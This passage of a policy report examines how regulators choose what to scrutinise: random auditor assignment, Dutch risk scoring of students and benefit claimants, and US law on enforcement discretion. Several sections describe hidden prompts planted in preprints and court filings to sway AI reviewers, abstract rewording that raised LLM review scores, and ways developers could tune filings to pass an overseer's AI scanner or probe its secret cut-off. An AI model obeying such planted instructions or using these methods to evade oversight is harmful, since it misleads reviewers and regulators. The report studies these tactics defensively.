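A related experiment in Gujarat suggests a better use of chance, which is to assign auditors at random. Plants there also had to hire private auditors. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* reports that these auditors said 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked their reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Because all three changes were made together, the effect of random assignment alone is unknown.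 But an AI developer that picks and pays its own outside evaluator gives that evaluator much the same incentive to report favorably. An overseer could assign evaluators at random even if there were too few developers to select among them by lottery.

### Papers with instructions for AI reviewers

Unlike a pollution monitor, which measures a physical quantity, a language model reads text that the overseen party may have written. Researchers submitting papers for peer review have already tried to exploit this. Other experts review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and the number of papers has grown quickly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that AAAI, an AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025)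 points out that most venues bar reviewers from using AI to assess papers, but that overworked reviewers are naturally tempted to do it anyway.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The instructions asked AI reviewers for a favourable review, and a human reader would normally not notice them. The authors came from 14 universities in eight countries, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 such papers.

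One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules on AI. The commentary that counted 18 papers rejects this defence and treats the instructions as a new form of research misconduct. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher of a biomechanics journal has since retracted an article that contained a hidden instruction.

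Conference organisers have also been adopting AI. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) noted that CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, warned reviewers against using language models. In 2026, Cox, Tang and colleagues announced in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that the organisers would pilot several AI-assisted tools, with people remaining responsible for the process. Authors therefore have more reason to think about how a model will read their work.

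It is less clear how well the hidden instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried some of the real ones on two papers and found no clear effect, and the model still listed weaknesses. But the test couldn't have shown much of a rise in ratings, because they already averaged 8 and 8.3 without the instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) used a much larger set of real reviews and concluded that the risk of manipulation was high.

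Authors may not need hidden instructions to sway an AI reviewer. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had AI reword papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version raised the average rating on a ten-point scale by 1.31 points when the reviewer was Google's Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 when it was OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini. By Gal's measure, it succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. The AI reviewers also gave the reworded papers higher marks for soundness.

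The rewording took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper, and it worked without knowledge of which model would review the paper. Both reviewers were small, cheap models, and the best current models may be harder to sway. But an overseer with thousands of documents to sort may well choose a cheap model.

Rewording is also much harder to police than a hidden instruction. An overseer can search a file for text that people can't see, and whoever put it there will struggle to explain why. A reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing, and the author may believe it is.

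Hidden instructions have also appeared in court filings. The technology site Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a Connecticut judge had found one in a motion from a man representing himself. The man said he was auditing the court's AI systems, much as the researcher had said about reviewers. A Brazilian labour court had already fined lawyers for using hidden instructions. A year earlier, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that invisible text could bias a summary or influence a triage system without the judge seeing it.

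### Safety filings that AI drafts and AI reads

No AI overseer has announced that it uses a model to rank filings, so there are no known cases of anyone gaming such a ranking. If overseers start using models this way, a large developer seems unlikely to hide instructions to the model in a filing. The overseer would know whom to punish, and being caught would hurt the company far more than a few extra questions would.

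Optimised wording is a more realistic problem. Developers can use their own models to draft a Model Report, and can ask another model which passages are likely to cause concern. Suppose an overseer's scanner flags a worrying report 80% of the time, and the developer prepares ten drafts of it. If the scanner's errors on the drafts were independent, the chance that at least one draft would pass is

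1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A developer that could test its drafts on the same scanner, or on a good imitation, would then have an 89% chance of finding one that passes. Real drafts would describe the same facts, so the scanner's errors on them would be correlated and the chance would be lower. This could happen without anyone at the company intending to deceive, if staff kept choosing the draft that the model scores best.

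An overseer might measure the scanner's recall on older reports, written for human readers, and find that it caught 80% of the worrying ones. That figure would no longer apply once developers wrote for the scanner. Judge models also tend to favour their own text, so the scanner might rate a report especially favourably if the developer drafted it with the same underlying model.

An overseer could check how much wording affects its scores by having a model rewrite the same passage several ways and scoring each version. If the scores vary widely, they are a poor measure of the facts. The overseer could also ask developers for more of the information in a fixed form, such as the number of runs in which a safeguard failed. A developer can still falsify a number, but it is easier to prove that a number is false than that a tone is misleading.

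The best protection is to compare the filing with something the developer didn't write for the overseer, such as test logs or the model's behaviour. People should also read some filings in full, including ones the scanner rated as harmless. The AI Office may be able to have people read every Model Report in full, which would remove most of the benefit of writing for the scanner.

Transcripts are different because an agent writes them, and they can include text from web pages and files the agent opened. A scanner may then read instructions that neither the developer nor the agent wrote. An overseer should test its scanner on transcripts containing such instructions before letting it close any transcript without human review.

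### Keeping the criteria secret

If companies need to know the selection rule to game it, the simplest response is not to publish it. The IRS keeps its scoring formula secret, and American law protects some such criteria from disclosure. Secrecy has few drawbacks at first, and companies have to guess what the rule is.

A secret cut-off may not stay secret, because the overseer reveals something about it whenever it acts. A company that could adjust its own score and see each time whether the overseer flagged it could locate a cut-off on a 100-point scale to within one point in seven attempts, by repeatedly halving the range. At one attempt per Model Report update, required only every six months, this would take about three years, but a company with a copy of the scanner could do it in minutes.

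Sometimes the overseen party can watch the overseer at work. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta monitored their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers more thoroughly.

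Keeping the selection criteria secret also prevents honest companies from learning which problems the overseer considers important, so they can't fix them. Outsiders can't check the rule, as with the FDA's one-day inspections. Large companies with many filings and former officials on staff will probably learn the criteria sooner than small ones.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that people respond to the rate of checking they expect. If people expect no more than the true rate, hiding that rate deters no more gaming than announcing it, at the same expected cost. Hiding the rate could help if people overestimated it or strongly disliked uncertainty. An overseer that already checks often enough to deter violations therefore has good reason to publish the rate while hiding which items it will check.

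### Choosing at random after the developer has committed

Knowing that selection is random doesn't help anyone avoid it unless they can learn the result before they act. The EPA's calendar was close to random with respect to the weather, but regulated parties could learn the dates in advance.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to audit automated decisions without revealing to the company which cases are being checked. They consider a company that wants to hide how differently its system treats two groups. In an audit of 400 cases, split equally between the groups, the company could hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Under their method, the company first commits to answers for a much larger set, say 2,000 cases. The auditor then retrieves 400 of those answers, using encryption that hides the selection from the company.

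The company would now have to change ten answers just to remove the excess gap from the full set, and more to be confident of passing. The paper's formula gives it a 95% chance of passing after about 220 changes, although fewer might be enough. The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it already knows. If there are five of these, and the company has an 80% chance of not recognising each one, the chance of exposing the company would be about 2% after two changes and 37% after 220.

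In calculations based on real datasets, the method often doubled the chance of detection. It helped much less when one of the groups was very small. The method catches only companies that alter their answers for the audit, and it wouldn't reveal problems that the audit's questions don't cover.

AI testers could apply the same principle without the encryption. The EU code lets the developer draw the random samples. The AI Office could instead require the developer to hand over a complete set of transcripts, or a digital fingerprint of the set that would reveal later changes, and then draw the sample itself. The developer could still leave out bad runs beforehand, so the Office would have to know how many runs to expect.

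Random reading may deter misconduct even when it is unlikely to find any. In the earlier example of five bad transcripts out of 10,000, a random sample of 500 had only a 23% chance of including at least one of them. But any chance above 4% would deter the firm that gains 4 from misconduct and loses 100 if caught. With 100 bad transcripts, the chance is above 99%. This assumes that the readers recognise the misconduct, that the developer knew about it and that a penalty follows.

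Random selection takes staff time and, with tax audits or factory inspections, burdens people who gave no cause for suspicion. And an experienced inspector may know where the worst offenders are, as Gujarat's regulator showed. An overseer would also struggle to justify ignoring a credible complaint because the random draw had picked someone else.

### Changing the criteria often

An overseer can also change its scanner's instructions, its cut-off or the features in its score, which makes past observations less useful to anyone trying to game the system. This works best when companies take longer to adapt than the overseer takes to make the change. Preparing a new model takes months, but Gal's rewording took five minutes, so an overseer that updated its criteria every year would do little to stop that kind of gaming.

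Repeated adjustment may also fail to produce a good rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that Hardt and colleagues had already shown that finding the best rule against strategic people is, in general, computationally intractable. It then proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve. These are worst-case results, and Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods under certain assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures. An overseer may find a good enough rule in practice, but it shouldn't expect to do so in a few rounds of updates.

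After each change, staff also have to validate the new rule on fresh labelled examples, and companies that comply in good faith have to work out what the overseer now wants. If the number of flagged filings then falls, the overseer can't tell whether conduct improved or the new rule misses more.

Reviewing a random sample the same way every year helps with this last problem. The overseer can change the scanner's score as often as it likes while people keep reading the same number of randomly chosen items and judging them by the same definitions. If the scanner's flags fall by half but the rate of misconduct in the random sample doesn't, the overseer has reason to suspect that companies have learned to write in ways that avoid the flags, or that its latest change to the score was a mistake.

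## The Dutch checks on students and benefit claimants

A selection rule can treat a group of people unfairly for years before anyone notices. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate for misusing a grant. The score used no information about where students' families came from, yet it flagged students with a migration background more often than others, and later steps widened the gap. Courts in The Hague and Luxembourg have considered whether people can object to a score that leads only to closer scrutiny or is only one input to someone else's decision.

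### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live with their parents receive a smaller grant than those who live independently. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. Some students register a false address to get the larger grant, so DUO sent inspectors to students' homes to check.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula for the score:

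risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those on the lowest vocational courses. Students got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. The adjustment, from 0 to 30 points, depended on differences between the ages in official records and on how long the student had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and 80 or more as very high. These examples assume an adjustment of zero:

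| Student | Points | Education factor | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, lowest vocational level, 1.5 km from parents | 95 | 1.2 | 114 | Very high |
| Aged 24, lowest vocational level, 1.5 km from parents | 65 | 1.2 | 78 | High |
| Aged 24, university, 1.5 km from parents | 65 | 0.8 | 52 | Medium |
| Aged 20, university, 30 km from parents | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | Low |

The two 24-year-olds differ only in their type of education, but only the vocational student counts as high risk.

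According to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the consulting firm PwC found that several parts of the selection model had no substantive justification and that DUO had not maintained them well, though it seems plausible that someone who rents a room near their parents is more likely to still live with them.

If DUO didn't know how far a student lived from their parents, the score was zero. This applied to 34,050 of the 248,649 students with the grant in 2014. DUO gave these cases low priority, so the students it knew least about were among the least likely to get a visit.

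### What people added to the score

DUO's analysts, not the score alone, chose which students to investigate, following written instructions based on the risk categories. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that migration background was not a criterion for a visit. But Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports, based on official statistics, that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often than others even when their scores were low. The score can't explain that difference, so the instructions or the analysts' choices must have caused it.

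Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. They asked 70 lawyers about students who had gone to court over the grant. The 32 who replied had handled 376 cases and said 367 of the students had a migration background (Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023)). PwC then concluded that the process as a whole had indirectly discriminated, although it had no data on students' origins. When Statistics Netherlands supplied the data, the education minister told parliament that "the bias was even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

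DUO might not have seen a problem in its own results. It fined about 10,000 students or reclaimed part of their grants, and inspectors visited another 12,000 without financial consequences. Counting every sanction as a confirmed case would have given a precision of about 45%, which looks respectable. But Cursor describes some of the evidence as extremely weak, and DUO lost a quarter of the court cases. The figure therefore partly measured DUO's own decisions rather than students' conduct, as happens when IRS audits end in a change because the taxpayer never replied.

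### Searching for bias without data on origin

Privacy law often prevents an agency from recording people's ethnic origin, which makes it hard to check whether a score discriminates. Holstege and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need this data. Its software splits all the students into two groups according to their characteristics, then keeps splitting whichever group has the most uneven results until another split would make the groups too small.

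A program that searches for differences will find some by chance. The researchers therefore built the groups from 80% of the students and checked the differences on the other 20%. They also used a stricter statistical threshold because they were testing several groups at once. In simulations without these precautions, the method often found bias where there was none.

The software found three groups for 2014. The researchers then used figures from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background.

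| Group | Students | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The software found the third group without data on anyone's origin, but anyone with DUO's formula could have predicted which students would score highly, because the software grouped them by education, age and distance, the three characteristics that the score mainly used. The method would be more useful for a complicated model with many inputs. Even then, someone would have to find out who is in the flagged group, as was done here with the official statistics.

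The method also compared how often students in each group were rated high risk, not how often the score was wrong. DUO had established the facts only for the 3,179 students it had chosen to review, so the selective-labels problem applies here too. The comparison therefore can't show whether the third group misused the grant more often. Holstege and colleagues say the tool alone can't establish unlawful discrimination.

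The table allows a rough estimate of how much disparity the score itself caused. If origin made no difference to the score within each group, about 28% of students with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 18% of the others. That probably understates the gap. It would mean that about 27% of high-risk students had a non-European background, whereas 98% of the students in the lawyers' court cases had a migration background. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the lawyers used a broader category and only some students went to court, but the difference is so large that most of the disparity in those cases probably arose after the scoring.

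An auditor who tested only DUO's formula would have missed much of this. An AI overseer checking whether it treats developers evenly should likewise examine which transcripts its staff open and which cases they pursue, as well as what its scanner flags. It could apply the grouping method to the flags, sorting transcripts by language, length and task to find kinds that the scanner flags unusually often or almost never. People would then have to read some transcripts from each group to learn whether the conduct really differs.

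### What the discrimination cost

The minister apologised in March 2024. European law allows a neutral rule to disadvantage an ethnic group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria and concluded that the scoring was unlawful (Computable). To justify the criteria, DUO would have needed evidence that they helped find misuse, which it could have gathered by visiting randomly chosen students.

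In October 2024 a court in the province of Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully because the selection had discriminated, and that the evidence could not be used (Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*). The government has since repaid all the fines and reclaimed grants. In April 2026 it accepted liability for the harm and announced further compensation:

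- €2,000 each for the roughly 10,000 students whom DUO fined or made to repay money
- €500 each for the roughly 12,000 who had a visit without financial consequences

Students can instead ask for an individual assessment, and the whole process may take until 2030. The government has set aside €80 million, half of it to run the scheme. If everyone took the standard offer, the payments would total about €26 million, less than the cost of running the scheme.

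Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the government treats the evidence against them as unlawful too. A company is less likely than a student to escape a penalty by proving ethnic discrimination. But an AI overseer should record why it selected each case, so that it can defend a sound finding if someone challenges the selection.

### Why a flag alone affected private life

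SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains how it worked. Public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority supplied data in up to 17 categories, and a processor linked the files under pseudonyms. The risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable ones, and dropped everyone below a threshold. A unit at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate then reviewed the remaining cases and removed false alarms. If a case still seemed worth investigating, the minister sent a risk report to the bodies involved.

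Civil society groups challenged the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state replied that someone had to examine a discrepancy before any decision with legal consequences. The court accepted that a risk report might not lead to an investigation or penalty, and that an agency couldn't use it as the sole basis for enforcement. But it held that a report still had a significant effect on the person's private life. The government could keep the report for two years, and the participating bodies could use it for up to 20 months. Police and prosecutors could ask for it, and the person might never learn that it existed.

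The state kept the model and its warning signs secret so that people couldn't adjust their behaviour, but the secrecy weakened its case in court. The state said SyRI was a simple decision tree, and the judges had no way to check. They also couldn't tell whether the model was biased against poorer people or immigrants, a particular concern because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. People flagged by mistake would have struggled to defend themselves. Staff checked for false alarms, but this didn't solve these problems because the state also kept secret how they made the final selection.

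The court agreed that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud and didn't require it to publish the whole model. It objected that other safeguards didn't make up for the secrecy, and noted that no independent body reviewed each project in advance. It also found too few limits on how much data could be used. The court struck down the SyRI rules, and the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case. Following this reasoning, an AI overseer could keep its scanner's prompts secret from developers but let an independent auditor test them.

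The childcare-benefits scandal did far more damage. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay all the benefit they had received, often over small mistakes in their paperwork. It also scored applications with a model that gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed high-scoring applications by hand without knowing why the model had flagged them. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model helped choose whom to check, but strict repayment rules and officials who presumed guilt caused much of the harm. DUO's score discriminated even though it left out nationality, so removing an obviously suspect input is not enough to prevent discrimination.

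### When a score is itself a decision

The Hague court left open whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

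In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how this applies to scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights secret, and said it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is already a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise people would have no effective protection, because the duty to explain the score would fall only on the bank, which would lack the information the credit agency holds. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depended on a finding of fact about how banks used the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low.

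In February 2025, in a case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Whether a triage score qualifies

A triage score about a person could easily count as a decision in the broad sense the CJEU uses. It is harder to judge how strongly the overseer relies on the score and how much the score affects the person.

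DUO's score had less influence on the outcome than SCHUFA's. About 42,600 students were high risk in 2014 alone, while inspectors visited about 22,000 students over the whole period, so they can't have visited most students with high scores. DUO could argue that analysts made the real choice of whom to visit. The students could reply that the score largely decided whom the analysts considered, and that a home visit by fraud inspectors is a serious intrusion. The SyRI judgment supports the students' point about seriousness, but the court applied a different law.

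The answer also depends on what the overseer does with the score:

- If it only orders a queue that staff get through quickly, the effect on anyone is probably too small.
- If staff investigate nearly everyone with a high score, the case resembles SCHUFA's, even if an official signs off each investigation.
- If a model closes complaints unread, nobody else makes a decision, so the process is fully automated. A parent who reported that a chatbot had encouraged their child to self-harm might argue that losing any human review affected them significantly.

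Even if a score qualifies, a law can authorise its use, and the GDPR's preamble specifically mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The CJEU says such a law must include measures against errors and discrimination, and must let people ask for human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, so it follows a separate data protection regulation with a very similar rule.

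The rule may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, says the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* doesn't mention automated decisions. None of this is law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

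Article 22 protects only human beings, so a company that develops AI can't use it to object to a scanner that flags its transcripts or a score that puts its filing first in line for review. A person who develops models alone might be able to, as might a whistleblower or a member of the public whose complaint a model has closed. A company has the right to be heard before the Commission fines it under the AI Act, but that right arises only after the Commission has chosen to pursue the case.

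## United States law on who is selected for scrutiny

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the European rule on automated decisions. Someone who objects to how a federal agency chose its cases must rely on ordinary administrative law, which judges developed for choices made by human officials. That law gives agencies wide enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose whom to investigate or prosecute.

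Suppose a hospital pharmacist reports to a federal agency that an AI ordering system changed several doses without logging the changes. The agency receives 10,000 reports a year about AI systems, and staff read the 2,000 that a triage model scores highest. The pharmacist's report is short and mentions no injury, so it gets a low score and nobody reads it. Six months later, the same ordering system harms a patient at another hospital.

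Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability requires a forum that can ask about someone's actions, discuss the answers and impose a sanction. The patient can't even start by asking, because nobody has told them there was a report.

The example is hypothetical, and how federal law would apply to it is partly guesswork. Most laws that specifically require reports of AI incidents are state laws, and state courts may treat them differently.

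### Why courts rarely review a refusal to enforce

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas told the FDA that the states were using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved, and asked it to issue warnings, seize the drugs and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused. All nine justices let the refusal stand, and eight held that courts should presume they can't review such decisions.

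The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge agency action in court, including a failure to act, unless the law commits the matter to the agency's discretion. The majority held that refusals to enforce normally fall within this exception, for four reasons:

- An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win and whether its resources are better spent elsewhere, and it can do this better than a court.
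- An agency that refuses to act isn't using its power to coerce anyone.
- When an agency does act, the action gives a court something definite to review.
- The choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which courts have long left alone.

The first reason fits the pharmacist's report badly, because nobody weighed anything about that report. The agency could reply that it weighed the options when it set the cut-off, and decided that staff do more good by reading 2,000 reports properly than by skimming 10,000. A court would probably accept that. But the agency would then be defending a general policy rather than a single refusal, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in 1994 that general enforcement policies are easier to review. The court meant policies that an agency had formally stated, though, and a cut-off inside software may never be formally stated.

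Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court's example was a law on union elections, under which the labour secretary "shall investigate" a member's complaint and must sue if there is probable cause to believe a violation occurred. A law requiring an agency to read every AI incident report from a hospital would give a court a similar standard to apply.

The Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Brennan listed other cases that the ruling did not decide, such as an unconstitutional refusal to enforce or one made in return for a bribe. Sunstein (1985) argued in *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* that courts still had legitimate grounds to review some failures to enforce.

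Abdication is hard to prove, even against a regulator of dangerous technology. A Justice Department brief describes a case in which people wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take enforcement action. The appeals court found no adequate standard in the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's regulations, and it rejected the claim of abdication.

AI triage makes this argument even harder to make, because the Court referred to a policy that an agency had "consciously and expressly adopted". A model might give low scores to nearly every report from small hospitals without anyone having chosen that result or knowing about it. The agency could then neglect those reports as completely as it would under a deliberate policy, but there would be no conscious decision to challenge.

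Justice Marshall agreed with the result in the case but objected to the presumption. He thought courts should review refusals to enforce, and defer to an agency that is sensibly allocating limited resources. He also noted that the Act requires an agency to give reasons when it denies certain written requests, and that the FDA had given the prisoners its reasons. The pharmacist might therefore do better to file a formal petition for enforcement than an incident report, because a petition is more likely to entitle the pharmacist to an answer, and someone has to read the petition to answer it.

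### What a selected firm can contest

A firm that the agency selects usually can't challenge the selection right away either. Courts review only final agency action, and opening an investigation is usually an early step. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that even a formal complaint by the Federal Trade Commission against an oil company wasn't final, because the company could raise its objections after the commission had decided the case.

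Once selected, however, the firm can dispute a demand for documents, answer the agency's findings and appeal a penalty. It can do all of this without knowing that a model picked it.

It is much harder to argue that the choice of target was itself unlawful. A claim of selective prosecution requires proof that the government spared others in a similar position and that it acted with a discriminatory purpose. Under a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, criminal defendants can see the prosecution's files on the matter only if they first produce some evidence that such people were spared, which will be hard for someone selected by a secret score.

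Discriminatory purpose is also hard to prove when a model makes the selection. The IRS audited Black taxpayers far more often than others, although its software had no data on race. That disparity is strong evidence of a discriminatory effect but weak evidence of intent. An agency that learned of such a disparity and kept the software would be more vulnerable to a claim of intentional discrimination, although American courts distinguish between accepting an effect and wanting it. DUO's case against the Dutch student collapsed because its selection had indirectly discriminated, but the student would probably have lost under the American test.

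The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes other possible lawsuits in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). People might claim that an AI system denied them due process or that its result was arbitrary. They might also argue that a system that narrows officials' discretion amounts to a new regulation, which the agency should have opened to public comment.

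The last argument has succeeded against a selection rule before. In 1999 an appeals court struck down an OSHA programme that let dangerous workplaces avoid most inspections if they did more for safety than the law required, because OSHA should have consulted the public first. But the employers who brought that case knew about the programme because OSHA had invited them to join it.

The pharmacist and the patient are in a much weaker position:

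| | Firm that the agency wrongly examines | Patient harmed by a system it wrongly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the agency made a choice | Yes, once a letter or an inspector arrives | Probably never |
| Has a decision to contest | Usually, at the end | No |
| Main obstacle to suing the agency | Has to wait for final action | The presumption in *Heckler*, and proving a right to sue |
| Other remedies | Can resist demands for documents | Can sue the developer or the hospital |

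Dowd, in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, notes that an agency's inaction doesn't stop injured people from suing others. Such a lawsuit may be worth more to the patient than any claim against the agency. The pharmacist's report would be useful evidence, if the patient's lawyers knew to ask for it.

The asymmetry also makes an agency that responds to complaints likely to set its cut-off where it examines too little. Firms that it examines without good reason complain to Congress and hire lawyers, while people harmed by a problem it missed rarely know that the agency missed it.

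### What an agency can keep secret

Congress has given the IRS unusually strong protection against having to disclose how it selects tax returns for audit. Under the tax code, no law requires the IRS to disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Congress added this provision in 1981, after two taxpayers, Philip and Susan Long, sued for data from the IRS's random audits. The provision therefore covers both the score used to select returns and the random-audit data, which are the best evidence for testing that score. Outside researchers have studied the random audits, but only with the agency's cooperation.

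Other agencies rely on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. It lets them withhold techniques for law-enforcement investigations, and guidelines whose release could reasonably be expected to help people circumvent the law. Courts have applied it to civil as well as criminal enforcement. If the pharmacist asked for the model's instructions and cut-off, the agency would probably cite this exemption.

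The case for secrecy is weaker for some of this information. Developers might exploit a published cut-off when they report their own incidents, but a pharmacist who wants the agency to read a report has no reason to keep it below the cut-off. Developers would also learn little from knowing that a random check had found serious cases in 1% of unread reports. An agency could publish that figure and keep the model's instructions secret.

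In 2020, ACUS said that the need to prevent gaming could justify telling the public less about AI used in enforcement than about AI that decides individual claims. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report that ACUS commissioned, proposes a stricter standard, under which agencies could withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighed the public interest. To withhold an error rate, an agency would need a more specific reason than a general worry about gaming.

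Disclosure also depends on whether the score still exists. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI tool doesn't automatically create a federal record. Much depends on whether the agency relied on the output in making a decision, shared it or built it into its own systems. The Archives sees no "one size fits all" approach, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026).

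The guidance lists common uses of AI, such as summarising documents and drafting text, but not triage. If a low score kept a report from being read, the agency seems to have relied on that score. The score might still count as an "intermediary" record, which staff may destroy once they have created the next record in the process. If the next record is a list of the 2,000 reports to read, the agency could keep the list and lawfully delete the 8,000 low scores. An investigator could then find the pharmacist's report in the archive but no record of why nobody had opened it.

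### What ACUS recommends for enforcement

In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*. The recommendation, which agencies are not required to follow, covers tools they use to monitor compliance, choose subjects for inspection or audit, and gather evidence.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends that, before adopting a tool, an agency consider whether it will make enforcement more efficient, accurate and consistent, and whether officials will be able to explain its output. The agency should also weigh the risks of bias, of handing decisions over to the tool, of harm to people's rights or safety, of exposing trade secrets and of losing public trust. ACUS also recommends safeguards such as checks on data quality and training for staff who use the results.

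These are sensible questions, but an agency could answer them all without finding out what its tool misses. "Accuracy" could mean only that most flagged cases turn out to be violations. The recommendation does not call for staff to examine a sample of the cases the tool did not flag.

ACUS's advice on notice has a similar gap. ACUS recommends that when an agency notifies a regulated person of an action during an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it should say whether an algorithmic tool gave it "a meaningful basis" for that action. A factory owner might then learn that a score had prompted an inspection, but the pharmacist and the patient would get no notice, because the agency took no action and neither is the regulated party.

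Agencies should also list on their websites the tools they meaningfully use to look for violations, with information about the data behind them. This would help the patient more than the advice on notice, because a lawyer who knew the agency sorted its reports with a model would know to ask for low-scored reports about the same system. But the listing wouldn't have to include an error rate.

Finally, ACUS wants agencies to give people an effective way to complain about a tool or its results. The pharmacist could use it after hearing nothing for months. The complaint would have to go to a person, though, because if the agency sent it through the same triage model, it might go unread too.

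Karanicolas anticipated some of these weaknesses, warning that focusing on transparency can weaken accountability and that adding human review isn't enough, because that review isn't always meaningful. In the example, even if staff carefully review all 2,000 high-scored reports, that doesn't help the other 8,000. Karanicolas also wanted agencies to plan for retiring tools that fail, but the final recommendation doesn't include this.

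ACUS based parts of its recommendation on White House rules that the Trump administration has since replaced. In The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research director, presents the recommendation as consistent with the new rules too.

### Whether triage counts as high-impact AI

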